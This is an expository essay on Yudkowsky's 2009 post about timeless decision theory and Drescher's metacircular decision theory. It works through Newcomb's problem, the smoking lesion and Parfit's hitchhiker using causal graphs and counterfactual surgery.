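# Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory" (2009)

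## The exchange behind the post and the ideas it assumes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available acts, given its beliefs and desires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, posted *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong on 20 August 2009, in reply to a comment by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. To compare its options, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them, including those it will never take, and the essay is about how it should do this. The first part sets out the method of Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as though it set the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. The second part discusses Drescher's proposal, metacircular decision theory (MCDT), in which the agent itself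 chooses which facts to set aside when it reasons about hypothetical actions. Yudkowsky argues that an agent already needs some decision theory to make that choice, and that agents who start from different theories may reach different answers.

### The exchange of August 2009

Yudkowsky had been mentioning TDT on LessWrong without publishing it, and in July 2009 he posted a list of problems he could not solve with it. On 13 August Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote often on the site, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He wrote at the top that there seemed to be "little hope" of seeing Yudkowsky's theory soon, so he had built an alternative from ideas in the forum and some of his own. A reader complained in the comments that people kept referring to TDT as if it were something real, when it existed only as unpublished material.

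Dai's proposal treats the agent as a program, S, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and has to return an output. He asked what follows from S returning one output rather than another. The choice affects every program that runs S on that input, as well as any program that instead runs a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S. Dai counted the physical universe as one of the programs containing S. The agent picks the output that leads to the best results across all the programs it cares about, without first using the input to revise the weights it gives them. The idea later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai deliberately left a large gap in it by assuming a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms reasonable beliefs about what the agent's output implies.

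That hole concerned what Yudkowsky and Dai both called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose definition you already know. When TDT turned out to be largely about the same thing, Dai asked why Yudkowsky had not said so earlier and saved everyone the guessing. Yudkowsky opened *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), posted on 19 August, with that question. He presented the post as a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory, and thought that a real explanation would take "a mini-book". His paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is the closest thing to that book.

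Drescher replied in the comments. He called the summary "very cool", worried that Yudkowsky might be assuming the answer he wanted to derive, and sketched MCDT as an alternative. He was a sympathetic reader who had already worked out a position of his own. He had a doctorate in computer science from MIT and had been a visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University. In his book *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006), which LessWrong readers often recommended to one another, he tries to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with our impression of ourselves as conscious beings who choose. He also analyses Newcomb's problem, the puzzle at the centre of the exchange. In his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued that even a deterministic universe leaves room for choices.

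Yudkowsky's answer grew too long for a comment, so he posted it as an article at 22:07 UTC on 20 August, less than two days after the *Ingredients*. (A list of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts compiled by riceissa gives the same time.) When a reader praised its clarity, he replied that he thought he had been "frantically blurting out a huge blog-comment response". The post shows signs of haste. It has no diagrams, although much of it describes operations on diagrams, and a reader who knows neither the classic puzzles nor the theory of causal graphs will be lost within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky had told newcomers in the *Ingredients* to study both subjects first.

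### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states it with the usual figures in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001). Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing your choices has already put the million in box B if it expected you to take only box B, and otherwise left the box empty. Yudkowsky, like most people on LessWrong, calls this predictor Omega.

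| | Omega expected you to take only B | Omega expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two dominant rules of choice in the literature, evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, conflict here. As the philosopher Boris Kment summarizes them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, evidential decision theory judges an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, while causal decision theory judges it by the agent's beliefs about its causal connections.

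Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. Suppose Omega is right 99 times in 100. Learning that you took only box B would make you 99% confident of getting the million, for an expected $990,000. Learning that you took both boxes would leave a 1% chance of the million plus a certain $1,000, for an expected $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

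Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Omega has already filled box B or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. Let q be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The CDT agent therefore takes both and nearly always leaves with $1,000.

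Philosophers dispute whether this counts against CDT. Kment writes that Newcomb cases support the theory, and many philosophers think that the two-boxer reasons correctly in a situation where someone has arranged to reward bad reasoning. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends the opposite view. Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that a rational agent could predictably end up poor. In the *Ingredients* he proposes to look first at which agents get the money, and then to work out how to do the same systematically. A reader who rejects that standard will not accept his description of two-boxing as losing, and much of his case for a new theory depends on that description.

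The smoking lesion is the standard problem for EDT. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often only because a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and a higher risk of cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. The EDT agent declines, because learning that it smoked would be bad news about its genes. The CDT agent smokes, because it would enjoy the cigarette and smoking has no effect on the gene or the cancer. Nearly everyone sides with the CDT agent here, and Yudkowsky calls the EDT answer "even crazier" than taking two boxes. He wanted a theory on which an agent takes one box and also smokes, but neither EDT nor CDT leads to both choices.

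### Causal graphs and screening off

The post explains what goes wrong in each rule using the account of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed. A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable, meaning a fact that could have turned out differently, and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and the variables it affects, directly or through other variables, are called its descendants. An equation gives each variable's value from its parents' values and a background factor, which stands for every influence the graph leaves out. The background factors must be independent of one another. If two of them are correlated, the graph is missing a common cause that must be added. Yudkowsky's argument for TDT depends heavily on this requirement.

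The smoking lesion needs only three variables:

smoking ← gene → cancer

The graph has no arrow between smoking and cancer. In an invented example, 20% of people have the gene. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer; of those who lack it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. The overall cancer rate is therefore 18%. Half of all smokers carry the gene, so learning that a stranger smokes raises the probability that they have it from 20% to 50%, and their probability of cancer from 18% to 30%. For a nonsmoker, the probability of cancer is about 12%. In the post's terms, the news about smoking sends a message up the arrow to the gene, and the revised belief about the gene sends another message down to cancer.

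If a genetic test had already shown that the stranger carries the gene, the news about smoking would not change the chance of cancer, which would stay at 50%. This is called screening off. Two variables that do not cause each other become independent once you know the state of their common causes, unless you also know about a shared effect. Suppose that smoking and cancer can each produce a cough. Among people with a cough, learning that someone does not smoke makes cancer likelier, even if you know all about their genes, because it rules out smoking as the cause of the cough. So the full rule, called D-separation, requires that you know the common causes and do not know about any common descendant.

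Screening off also complicates the verdict on EDT. If the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a taste for cigarettes, then an agent that notices its own taste already has evidence that it carries the gene, and smoking adds none. The philosopher Ellery Eells built a defence of EDT on this kind of inner sign, called a "tickle". EDT gives the wrong answer in the smoking lesion only if the agent cannot detect the tickle, or if the tickle does not carry all the information about the gene that smoking would.

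### Surgery on the act

Predicting whether a stranger who smokes will get cancer is different from asking what would happen if a given person smoked. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in the comments under his reply to Drescher. If a trustworthy source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, then on the ordinary causal picture nobody would have. In the first case, you look for the best explanation of the news. In the second, you keep the past as it was, change one event, and work out the consequences.

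Pearl's method for the second kind of question is counterfactual surgery. You pick the variable you want to vary, delete the equation that normally fixes its value, and set the value by hand. The variable now has no parents, so no message travels up from it. Its descendants keep their equations, and you recompute them. In the smoking lesion this means cutting the arrow from gene to smoking. The two calculations then differ in one term:

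after learning that someone smokes: P(cancer) = Σ P(gene state | smokes) × P(cancer | gene state)

after surgery on smoking: P(cancer) = Σ P(gene state) × P(cancer | gene state)

Σ adds up the two cases, gene present and gene absent. The first line gives 30%. The second gives 18%, the rate in the general population, and it still gives 18% if you set the variable to "does not smoke".

Yudkowsky reconstructs CDT as the rule of choosing by surgery on one's own physical act. He admits that the causal decision theorists he had read did not mention Pearl and took the probabilities of hypothetical outcomes as obvious, but he thinks their intuitions work the same way. The reconstruction yields the accepted answer. If smoking is worth 1 unit of pleasure and cancer is worth −100, surgery gives 1 − 18 = −17 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, so the agent smokes. An EDT agent with no tickle to condition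 on uses the ordinary conditional probabilities, gets −29 for smoking and about −12 for abstaining, and abstains.

Yudkowsky then points out that the CDT agent reaches the right decision using a wrong number. People who choose to smoke in this world get cancer 30% of the time, but the agent, which has just chosen to smoke, evaluated smoking using a risk of 18%. The error doesn't affect the decision because the same 18% appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving only the pleasure of the cigarette. A causal decision theorist can fairly answer that 18% is the correct risk for someone whom an outside force made to smoke, and was never meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky's complaint holds if the agent treats the figure as a prediction about itself, and he thinks an agent embedded in the physical world should be able to make such predictions.

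In Newcomb's problem the same shared number settles the choice the other way round from the one Yudkowsky wants. The post gives the agent's source code as the common cause. The code produces the agent's act, and an earlier state of the same code is what Omega inspected before deciding whether to fill box B:

act ← source code → Omega's prediction → contents of box B

Surgery on the act cuts the arrow from the agent's source code to the act, so the probability that box B is full stays at the base rate whatever the agent does. Suppose half of all players take one box and Omega is right 99% of the time. The base rate is then 50%, so the CDT agent values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. It takes both, and players who do that average $11,000.

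The agent would still take both boxes if it had a better estimate of the base rate. If it knew itself well enough to realise that Omega will have predicted two boxes, it would put the chance of a full box at 1%. It would then value taking two boxes at $11,000, which is accurate, and taking one box at $10,000, although players who take one box average $990,000. The error is now in its estimate for the option it rejects. As long as the agent uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, it will value taking two boxes $1,000 higher.

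Drawn this way, the two problems have the same structure. In each, a common cause affects both the act and the outcome the agent cares about, and the act has no effect on that outcome. CDT, which performs surgery on the act, therefore treats the two problems alike, and so does EDT, which conditions on the act. As a result, each theory gets only one of them right in Yudkowsky's view. He does distinguish the cases, noting in the *Ingredients* that an agent free to rewrite its own source code would rewrite it to take one box and to smoke. Rewriting the code before Omega inspects it changes what Omega finds, but changing how an agent decides doesn't change the gene it was born with. Omega's prediction depends on how the agent decides, and neither graph has a variable for that.

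## How timeless decision theory evaluates an action

TDT adds the missing variable, which represents the result of the agent's decision computation. Yudkowsky calls it the logical output. To explain why an agent should perform surgery on this variable, he starts with a small puzzle from Drescher's comment that involves no predictor.

### Drescher's contradiction

An agent can take any of the actions A1 to A7, and action Ai is worth exactly i. The agent knows this, and it also knows that it always takes the most valuable action available. It first finds that A7 is worth 7. Then it supposes that it chooses A6. Since it always chooses the best action and knows of one worth 7, it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but it contradicts the agent's knowledge that A6 is worth 6.

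The problem arises when the agent supposes something false while keeping every true fact. As Drescher describes it, the agent has to leave out some facts when it considers a hypothetical action, and the result depends on which ones. If it leaves out the value of A6, it infers that A6 is worth at least 7. If it leaves out the fact that it maximizes, it gets the right answer, 6. The same mistake could kill an agent that crosses the road only when the road is safe, because it could suppose that it crosses and infer that the road must be safe.

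### The formula and the surgery

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky gives a formula that, in ordinary notation, tells the agent to choose the action A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Here O ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(O) is the value the agent's utility function assigns to O. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by a probability and adds up the products. The vertical bar means "given", and "rest of universe" covers everything else the agent knows, including the initial conditions of its own computation, such as its utility function.

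The box-arrow, typed as []-> in the post, is philosophers' notation for "if this were so, that would be so". The post does not define it, and one reader guessed that it meant a mapping between data types. Yudkowsky had defined it a day earlier in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where P(X=x □→ Y | Z) is the probability that setting X to x by surgery on the causal graph leads to Y, given Z. A reader who rewrote the formula as a Python program instead used the ordinary conditional probability of O given that the program returns A. That version reintroduces Drescher's contradiction, because learning that a maximizer returned A6 is evidence that A6 is best.

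"This computation" means the formula itself. A formula can contain a description of itself by the same method that lets a program print its own source code. Yudkowsky calls this a Gödelian diagonal, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves.

In Drescher's puzzle the graph is a simple chain:

initial conditions → logical output → physical act → payoff

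To evaluate A6, the agent takes these steps:

1. It holds the initial conditions fixed.
2. It deletes the equation that makes the logical output the best action.
3. It sets the logical output to A6 by hand.
4. It recomputes everything downstream. Its body performs A6, and the payoff is 6.

The same steps give 7 for A7, so the agent takes A7. It can't make the bad inference from "the output is A6" to "A6 is best", because that inference requires the equation the agent deleted.

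Yudkowsky accepts that you can infer what you calculated from what you chose, once the choice is made. If you forgot a decision and somebody trustworthy told you that you had chosen A6, you should conclude that you had calculated a higher value for A6. Surgery applies while you are still deciding. It also prevents a regress, because an agent that had to predict its own output before choosing would have to finish the computation it was still running. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why decisions involve counterfactuals.

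A CDT agent also avoids the contradiction, because it cuts the graph at the physical act. So the puzzle supports cutting the graph somewhere, but it gives no reason to cut at the logical output rather than at the act.

In October 2009, in the comments under Robin Hanson's *What Program Are You?* (2009), Yudkowsky described a deeper difficulty, which he had noticed only after reading Drescher. An agent that supposes its output is A2 should conclude that similar mechanisms will also output A2, but not that A2 is better than A1, although both follow from the supposition. He saw two possible repairs. The agent might separate its deductions about physical machines from those inside its own decision. Or logical facts might have something like a causal order, with "A2 is better than A1" as a parent of "the output is A2", so that surgery could cut the link between them. The August post assumes such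 an order.

### Whether the agent needs a causal graph

Yudkowsky found UDT "even stranger" than TDT. On his reading, a UDT agent ignores every fact except which inputs its computation has received. It has fixed weights on possible universes and presumably a causal graph for each one. It counts every instance of its computation that has received the same inputs, even instances that Omega imagines in impossible universes, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3 instead of 1. It then uses the graphs to work out the effects, across all these universes, of setting its logical output to each action.

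Dai replied that the causal graphs did not sound like his theory, and he solved Drescher's puzzle without them. In his solution, the world is a short program that contains S, the agent's program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The world program gives S the information that action Ai is worth i, takes the action S returns, and looks up its value. To evaluate A6, the agent substitutes "return A6" for S and runs the rest, which gives 6. The agent never considers why S returned A6, so it doesn't make the bad inference. Dai added that this assumes the "mathematical intuition" module works this way.

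Yudkowsky replied that the module does not explain the steps he was trying to describe. One part of it must find what depends on the agent's output, a step he called "still magic", and another must compute the consequences of a given output, for which Pearl has a method. He granted that an agent able to run all of reality outside itself as a program might not need causal graphs. But a physical agent cannot separate itself from the world that completely, because even the gravitational pull of its computer depends on transistors whose states it has not yet computed. A perfectly separated agent would still need some rule against concluding that A6 had beaten A7. He thought a non-causal rule for this would be very interesting.

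After reading a paper by Pearl, Dai gave a new answer, that he *wanted* his agent to assume A6 had the higher value while predicting A6's consequences. If a very similar agent is about to face the same choice, the assumption helps his agent predict that the other will choose A6 too. After making the prediction, his agent discards the assumption and evaluates the predicted results separately.

Another reader proposed much the same separation. When an agent simulates itself choosing A6, the simulated self may believe that A6 is best, but the agent need not adopt that belief, just as someone who simulates a piece of paper with "1+1=3" written on it need not believe the sum. Yudkowsky answered that this calls for formal rules about which inferences the agent may take from the simulation. It has to take some, or it could never learn from the simulation that Omega would have left box B empty.

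Dai is right about the puzzle as stated. Replacing S with a constant is already a kind of surgery, and you don't need a graph when the world program shows every place where S appears. But when nobody supplies that program, the agent has to discover which parts of the world depend on its output, and neither theory had a method for doing so.

### Two calculators and the tie between copies

Drescher's other objection concerned Newcomb's problem. In TDT, when the agent's logical output changes, Omega's simulation of the agent changes with it. Drescher asked whether this simply postulates the favoured answer. One person reasons, "If I took both boxes, the simulation would have done so too," while another reasons, "If I took both boxes, the simulation might not match me, even though in fact it does." The dispute is about which of them is right, so stipulating that the copies vary together assumes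 the first answer without arguing for it. Drescher suspected that TDT formalized a proposal he had already criticized, the philosopher John Leslie's idea that you should choose as though also choosing for other agents of similar causal structure. He later raised the same worry about UDT, because whoever writes the world program with one S for both the agent and the simulation has already decided that they vary together.

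Yudkowsky's reply starts from the rule of screening off. Suppose someone copies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus in sealed envelopes. Opening the envelope on Mars will change your beliefs about what the one on Venus contains, unless you read the letter before it was copied, in which case the correlation disappears.

Now suppose you send two calculators instead, one to Mars and one to Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You have examined their complete physical state but have not done the multiplication. Since you know all their physical common causes, the rule implies that your uncertainty about the two displays is independent. Yet if you see the calculator on Mars show 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could have traveled between them. So a graph in which the factory is the only common ancestor breaks the rules for causal graphs.

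To repair the graph, you have to add a common cause that you had not observed. Yudkowsky adds the result of 123 × 456 itself, as a parent of both displays:

display on Mars ← result of 123 × 456 → display on Venus

Seeing the calculator's display on Mars changes your beliefs about the result of the calculation, and therefore about the display on Venus. The new variable, which represents that result, also resembles an ordinary cause in that its effects can be imperfect evidence about it. If the transistors were slightly unreliable, and two calculators showed 56,088 while another showed 56,086, you would treat all three displays as evidence about the correct product.

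In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and Omega's earlier act take the place of the displays. The agent has inspected its own source code, and perhaps Omega's too, which includes a copy of the agent's code and the intention to simulate it. It does not yet know what it will decide. Neither act causes the other, yet they remain correlated, so the graph again needs an unobserved common cause. Yudkowsky interprets this as the output of the agent's own expected-utility calculation:

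act ← logical output → Omega's prediction → contents of box B

Yudkowsky extends the argument from calculators to Newcomb's problem by claiming that an agent can be uncertain about its own decision in the same way you were uncertain about 123 × 456. The agent knows exactly which computation it is running but not the result. This is plausible if Omega runs a copy of the agent's program. It is less clear for a human player facing a good psychologist, since the player has never seen their own source code and an unnoticed character trait could explain the correlation between their choice and the prediction. Yudkowsky takes the problem to stipulate that players who inspect themselves in advance find no such trait, and he invites readers to offer another causal graph that fits the same facts.

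A LessWrong post of September 2009, *Decision theory*, describes an agent that performs surgery on its physical "innards" instead, so its graph needs no variable for the result of a computation. The agent reasons that if its innards were the one-boxing sort, Omega would have scanned its brain and put the million in box B, so it takes one box. The example shows that there is more than one causal route to taking one box. It is not quite the counterexample that Yudkowsky requested, because Yudkowsky's agent has already observed its innards and still finds a correlation.

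A causal decision theorist could accept Yudkowsky's enlarged graph and still take both boxes, because surgery on the physical act in that graph does not change what is in box B. The calculator example gives a reason, independent of Newcomb's problem, for thinking that the agent and its simulation share a parent. This partly answers Drescher, but it does not show that the agent should perform its surgery on that parent. For that, Yudkowsky relies on his view, stated in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, that counterfactuals are "non-observable constructs" which we may construe in whatever way makes agents win. A defender of two-boxing can reject the argument at this step, because that view assumes Yudkowsky's standard of winning.

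The construction of the graph also remains informal. Yudkowsky had no algorithm for it, and the learning programs of the time could recover only small causal networks without logical variables. In practice, a person works out the graph from the story. Yudkowsky told Dai that he had taken a few simple logical inferences and "grafted them onto causal graphs". Dai pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple mathematical statement like P=NP. In a later discussion, Drescher asked whether causation between mathematical facts was coherent and, if someone did have a module that could detect it, why they wouldn't use that module directly to make the decision.

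### Three problems worked through

Given a graph, the calculations are short. The three rules lead to these choices:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | take both | take one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

In Newcomb's problem, setting the logical output changes both the agent's action and Omega's prediction. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the TDT agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

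In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver who is very good at predicting people comes by. Yudkowsky suggests the driver could be Omega, or perhaps Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. The driver will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you get there. You are entirely selfish, nobody can enforce the deal, and paying or refusing will have no later effects.

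Once in the city, a CDT agent sees that paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened, and keeps the money. An EDT agent already knows that it is safe, so paying would only be evidence that it will be $100 poorer, and it refuses too. The driver foresees this and leaves both agents in the desert.

The TDT agent's logical output affects the payment, but it also affects the driver's prediction and therefore the rescue:

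payment ← logical output → driver's prediction → rescue

When the agent sets the output to "refuse", it recomputes all the descendants, including those whose values it already knows. It concludes that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. Suppose it values its life at $1,000,000 and the driver is never wrong. Paying is then worth $999,900 and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. If the driver were sometimes wrong, but equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying would still be worth more at any accuracy above about 50.003%.

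Yudkowsky stresses that the agent decides to pay in one step, without having promised itself beforehand that it would. It need not have known about the driver's prediction at the time, as long as it later has good evidence that the driver was predicting with reasonable accuracy. But an agent standing safely in the city must then give weight to a death that it knows did not happen. CDT agents do not reason this way about the past, and people who share their intuitions will find the payment as strange as taking one box.

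In the smoking lesion problem, the agent starts from its own initial conditions. If it likes cigarettes, its utility function has a positive term for smoking, and according to Yudkowsky the agent can already infer from this term, which is Eells's "tickle", that it has the gene. In the earlier invented example, where carriers have a 50% risk of cancer, smoking has an expected utility of −49 and abstaining has −50, so the agent smokes. It also correctly forecasts its own risk as 50%, whereas the CDT agent used the general rate of 18%.

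Drescher objected to this in the comments. Suppose everyone wants to smoke, but the gene makes the desire stronger, and people with stronger desires are more likely to smoke. An agent can inspect its own utility function and still not know whether its desire is the stronger kind that comes with the gene or the weaker kind that comes without it, so its estimate of its cancer risk stays at the base rate.

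The objection does not change the agent's choice, since surgery on the logical output does not affect the gene and the agent still smokes. But it undermines the claim that the agent also gets its forecast right. Deciding to smoke gives the agent some evidence that its desire is of the stronger kind and that its risk is above the 18% it used to decide. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about CDT. In the post he says only that TDT as formulated does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own utility function, but Drescher's agent can observe its own.

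### Which computation the agent is

TDT is easiest to apply when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. In a version that Dai used, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because it gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. A TDT agent playing its exact copy compares the 5 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperates. Yudkowsky lists mutual cooperation among the theory's results in the 2010 paper. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, restates the case for TDT over EDT and CDT using Bayesian networks, the probabilistic diagrams that underlie causal graphs.

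Real opponents are rarely copies of each other. Drescher imagined playing a single round against Yudkowsky. He agreed that they both carry out roughly the same decision computation at some level of abstraction, and that this would let both of them win. But he hesitated to identify himself with that computation, because at that level neither of them is himself any more. Drescher wants points for Gary, and the shared computation doesn't include that preference.

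Drescher therefore restated the theory from the standpoint of one physical agent. A CDT counterfactual includes whatever lies causally downstream of the act. He defined a "TDT-counterfactual" that also includes whatever lies downstream of the same computation wherever else it is running, at least approximately. He can then reason that if he, Gary, were to cooperate, Yudkowsky would too, so the sense in which they act together is a conclusion of his reasoning. He believed the two formulations recommend the same choices. He preferred his own partly because people are not hardwired with TDT and need to be persuaded to adopt it, which is harder if they must first agree that they are an abstract computation.

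Both versions depend on knowing which computation an agent carries out. Hanson, an economist, argued in *What Program Are You?* that there is no fact about which computation that is. You can divide any physical object into a program and its data in a vast number of ways. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and differs only in its data. At the other, every distinct physical state is its own program with no data. If you choose as though you set the output of your program, then you choose for every object in the universe under the first division, and only for your present state under the second.

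Yudkowsky answered that "this computation" refers to the one equation in the formula, not to anybody's brain. TDT assumes that the agent implements that equation, and the agent uses general mathematical reasoning to work out what else follows if the equation has a given result. He compared this to typing 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator and seeing 6. You can take the result as the sum of 3 and 3, as a fact about an arrangement of transistors, or as proof that 3 + 3 is even. If your reasoning is sound, these readings will lead to compatible predictions about what a second calculator will show. He asked for a case in which it mattered which computation an agent took itself to be.

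One reader asked whether, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between players with different programs, the first player should treat its choice as settling both moves or only its own. Yudkowsky replied that an observer watching two strangers play would face the same question if they knew part of each player's source code and learned what one had chosen. He concluded that the problem belonged to a general theory of reasoning about unknown logical facts, which TDT depends on but does not include. Other readers defended TDT by pointing out that CDT also needs someone to specify the agent's options, yet no one accuses CDT of letting a player choose both moves.

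The comparison is fair, but it is usually obvious which body a CDT agent controls. A TDT agent needs to know how far its choice also determines the choices of others who reason somewhat as it does, and whether it cooperates can depend on the answer. A related problem is that an agent with limited computing power can only approximate the equation. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know whether the equation should then refer to the approximation or to the ideal calculation.

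## Metacircular decision theory and its dependence on a starting theory

TDT gives the agent a fixed rule about which facts to set aside when it supposes an action. Drescher wanted the agent to work out that rule for itself. He sketched how it could in his comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky replied that the agent would need a decision theory to work out the rule.

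### Decision theories as choices of facts

Drescher's agent knows some facts about the universe, including facts about itself, and can infer others. It prefers some sets of facts to others, and it takes the action that implies the set it likes best. The A6 puzzle shows that such an agent must leave something out when it supposes an action it will not take. Drescher proposed that decision theories differ in what they leave out.

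On this account, a CDT agent reasons from physical law as it applies to the future and from every fact about the past and present except those about its own internal decision-making state. The contents of box B are a fact about the present, so the agent treats them as the same whichever act it considers.

If the agent may also reason from facts about the future, the result is what Drescher called "fatalist decision theory". Suppose one of those facts is that the agent will take both boxes. Supposing that it takes one then gets it nowhere, and choice is futile. Drescher remarked that most people think this follows from determinism. (He abbreviated the theory to FDT, which now usually stands for functional decision theory, a later relative of TDT.)

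Yudkowsky obtained EDT by leaving the selection of facts unspecified. This is the least convincing part of the classification, because an EDT agent does follow a definite rule. It revises its beliefs as it would if it learned that it had performed the act.

Yudkowsky restated TDT in the same terms. But Drescher had written only about omitting facts, and Yudkowsky was unsure whether MCDT also allowed an agent to recalculate known facts, as TDT does.

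### The procedure

An MCDT agent treats the selection of facts as one more choice, which Drescher called a meta-choice. With the correction he added to his comment, the procedure is:

1. The agent considers different sets of facts that it could omit.
2. For each set, it evaluates its possible actions using the remaining facts and finds the winning action.
3. It rejects the set if the winning action is inconsistent with anything it knows, including the facts it had omitted.
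4. From the sets that are left, it selects the one that leads to the best outcome.
5. It repeats the meta-choice until doing so no longer changes the action it would take. It has then reached a fixed point.

Drescher did not mind if no computer could carry this out exactly, since the agent could "muddle through" with an approximation.

He added step 3 because of the A6 puzzle, in which an agent that omitted the value of A6 could settle on that action. The check lets the agent notice that a maximizer would not take an action worth 6 when it could have 7, so it rejects that set of facts. In a second edit, Drescher suggested that the check could probably replace the repetition in step 5.

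Yudkowsky also stipulated that the agent should treat its whole probability distribution as part of the universe, as if every possibility were real. He wanted this to handle problems where an agent does better overall by giving up money even after a coin toss has ruled out its reward. He acknowledged that the stipulation still needed justification.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares two sets of facts. The first includes the fact that its source code is functionally equivalent to Omega's simulation, but omits any facts about which choice they both make. Using this set, if the agent supposes that it takes one box, it infers that the simulation did too and that box B is full. The second set, which a CDT agent uses, omits the equivalence and keeps the agent's beliefs about what the simulation chose. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the first set leads the agent to take one box, for an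 average of $990,000, and the second leads it to take both, for an average of $11,000, so it selects the first. Drescher expected the same reasoning to lead the agent to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a functionally equivalent player.

Many people would accept that a good decision theory should approve of itself, and would use this to test theories they had arrived at in other ways. Drescher went further and wrote: "Metacircular consistency *is* the theory; it is the algorithm." If he was right, nobody would need to argue for one-boxing or for a particular kind of counterfactual, because an agent could start with the bare procedure and find the right answers. This would also have answered his own complaint that TDT assumes its answer to Newcomb's problem.

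### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in the second part of *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the procedure is incomplete. An agent that asks which facts it would be wise to use is imagining different source codes it could have. To compare them, it must calculate what would happen if it adopted each one. This is a question about hypothetical actions, so the agent needs a method for answering such questions before it begins. Agents that begin with different methods may reach different fixed points, or conceivably none, for instance if an agent using either of two procedures judges the other to be better and so keeps switching between them.

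The gap is in step 4, where the agent selects the facts that "lead to" the best outcome. Drescher's comparison of $990,000 with $11,000 assumes that box B would be full if the agent selected the first set and empty if it selected the second. A CDT agent would instead use the same probability of a full box for both sets, so the facts that lead to two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. It would therefore keep its own set of facts and take both boxes. Drescher's solution to Newcomb's problem thus makes the same assumption in the meta-choice that he had accused Yudkowsky of making in the causal graph.

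Yudkowsky concluded that MCDT looked like a test of reflective consistency, which an agent has when it does not wish it had a different decision procedure. But he allowed that Drescher might have had in mind a further rule for how the agent should calculate the effect of ignoring a fact. He also allowed that an intuitively appealing version of the procedure might have only one fixed point, whatever theory the agent started from, and he would have considered that version a good candidate for the correct decision theory.

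### The agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m.

Yudkowsky illustrated the objection with a CDT agent that applies MCDT at 7 a.m. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which he later co-wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, develops the case. The agent can replace its source code at 7 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's problem at 9. Which code it should install depends on when Omega examines the agent.

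Suppose it will play twice, against two Omegas that are each right 99% of the time. One scanned it at 6 a.m. and the other will scan it at 8 a.m.

The new code will be running when the second Omega makes its scan, so the rewrite physically affects that prediction. Code that one-boxes is therefore better to install even by CDT's standards, with an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for code that two-boxes.

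The first Omega made its scan an hour before the rewrite, and nothing the agent does at 7 a.m. can affect that scan. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that this Omega filled the box, it values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

The agent therefore installs a hybrid that takes one box from the second Omega and two from the first. Here are the totals for both games:

| Code installed at 7 a.m. | Total the CDT agent expects | Average total for agents who install it |
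|---|---|---|
| CDT (two boxes both times) | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| TDT (one box both times) | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |
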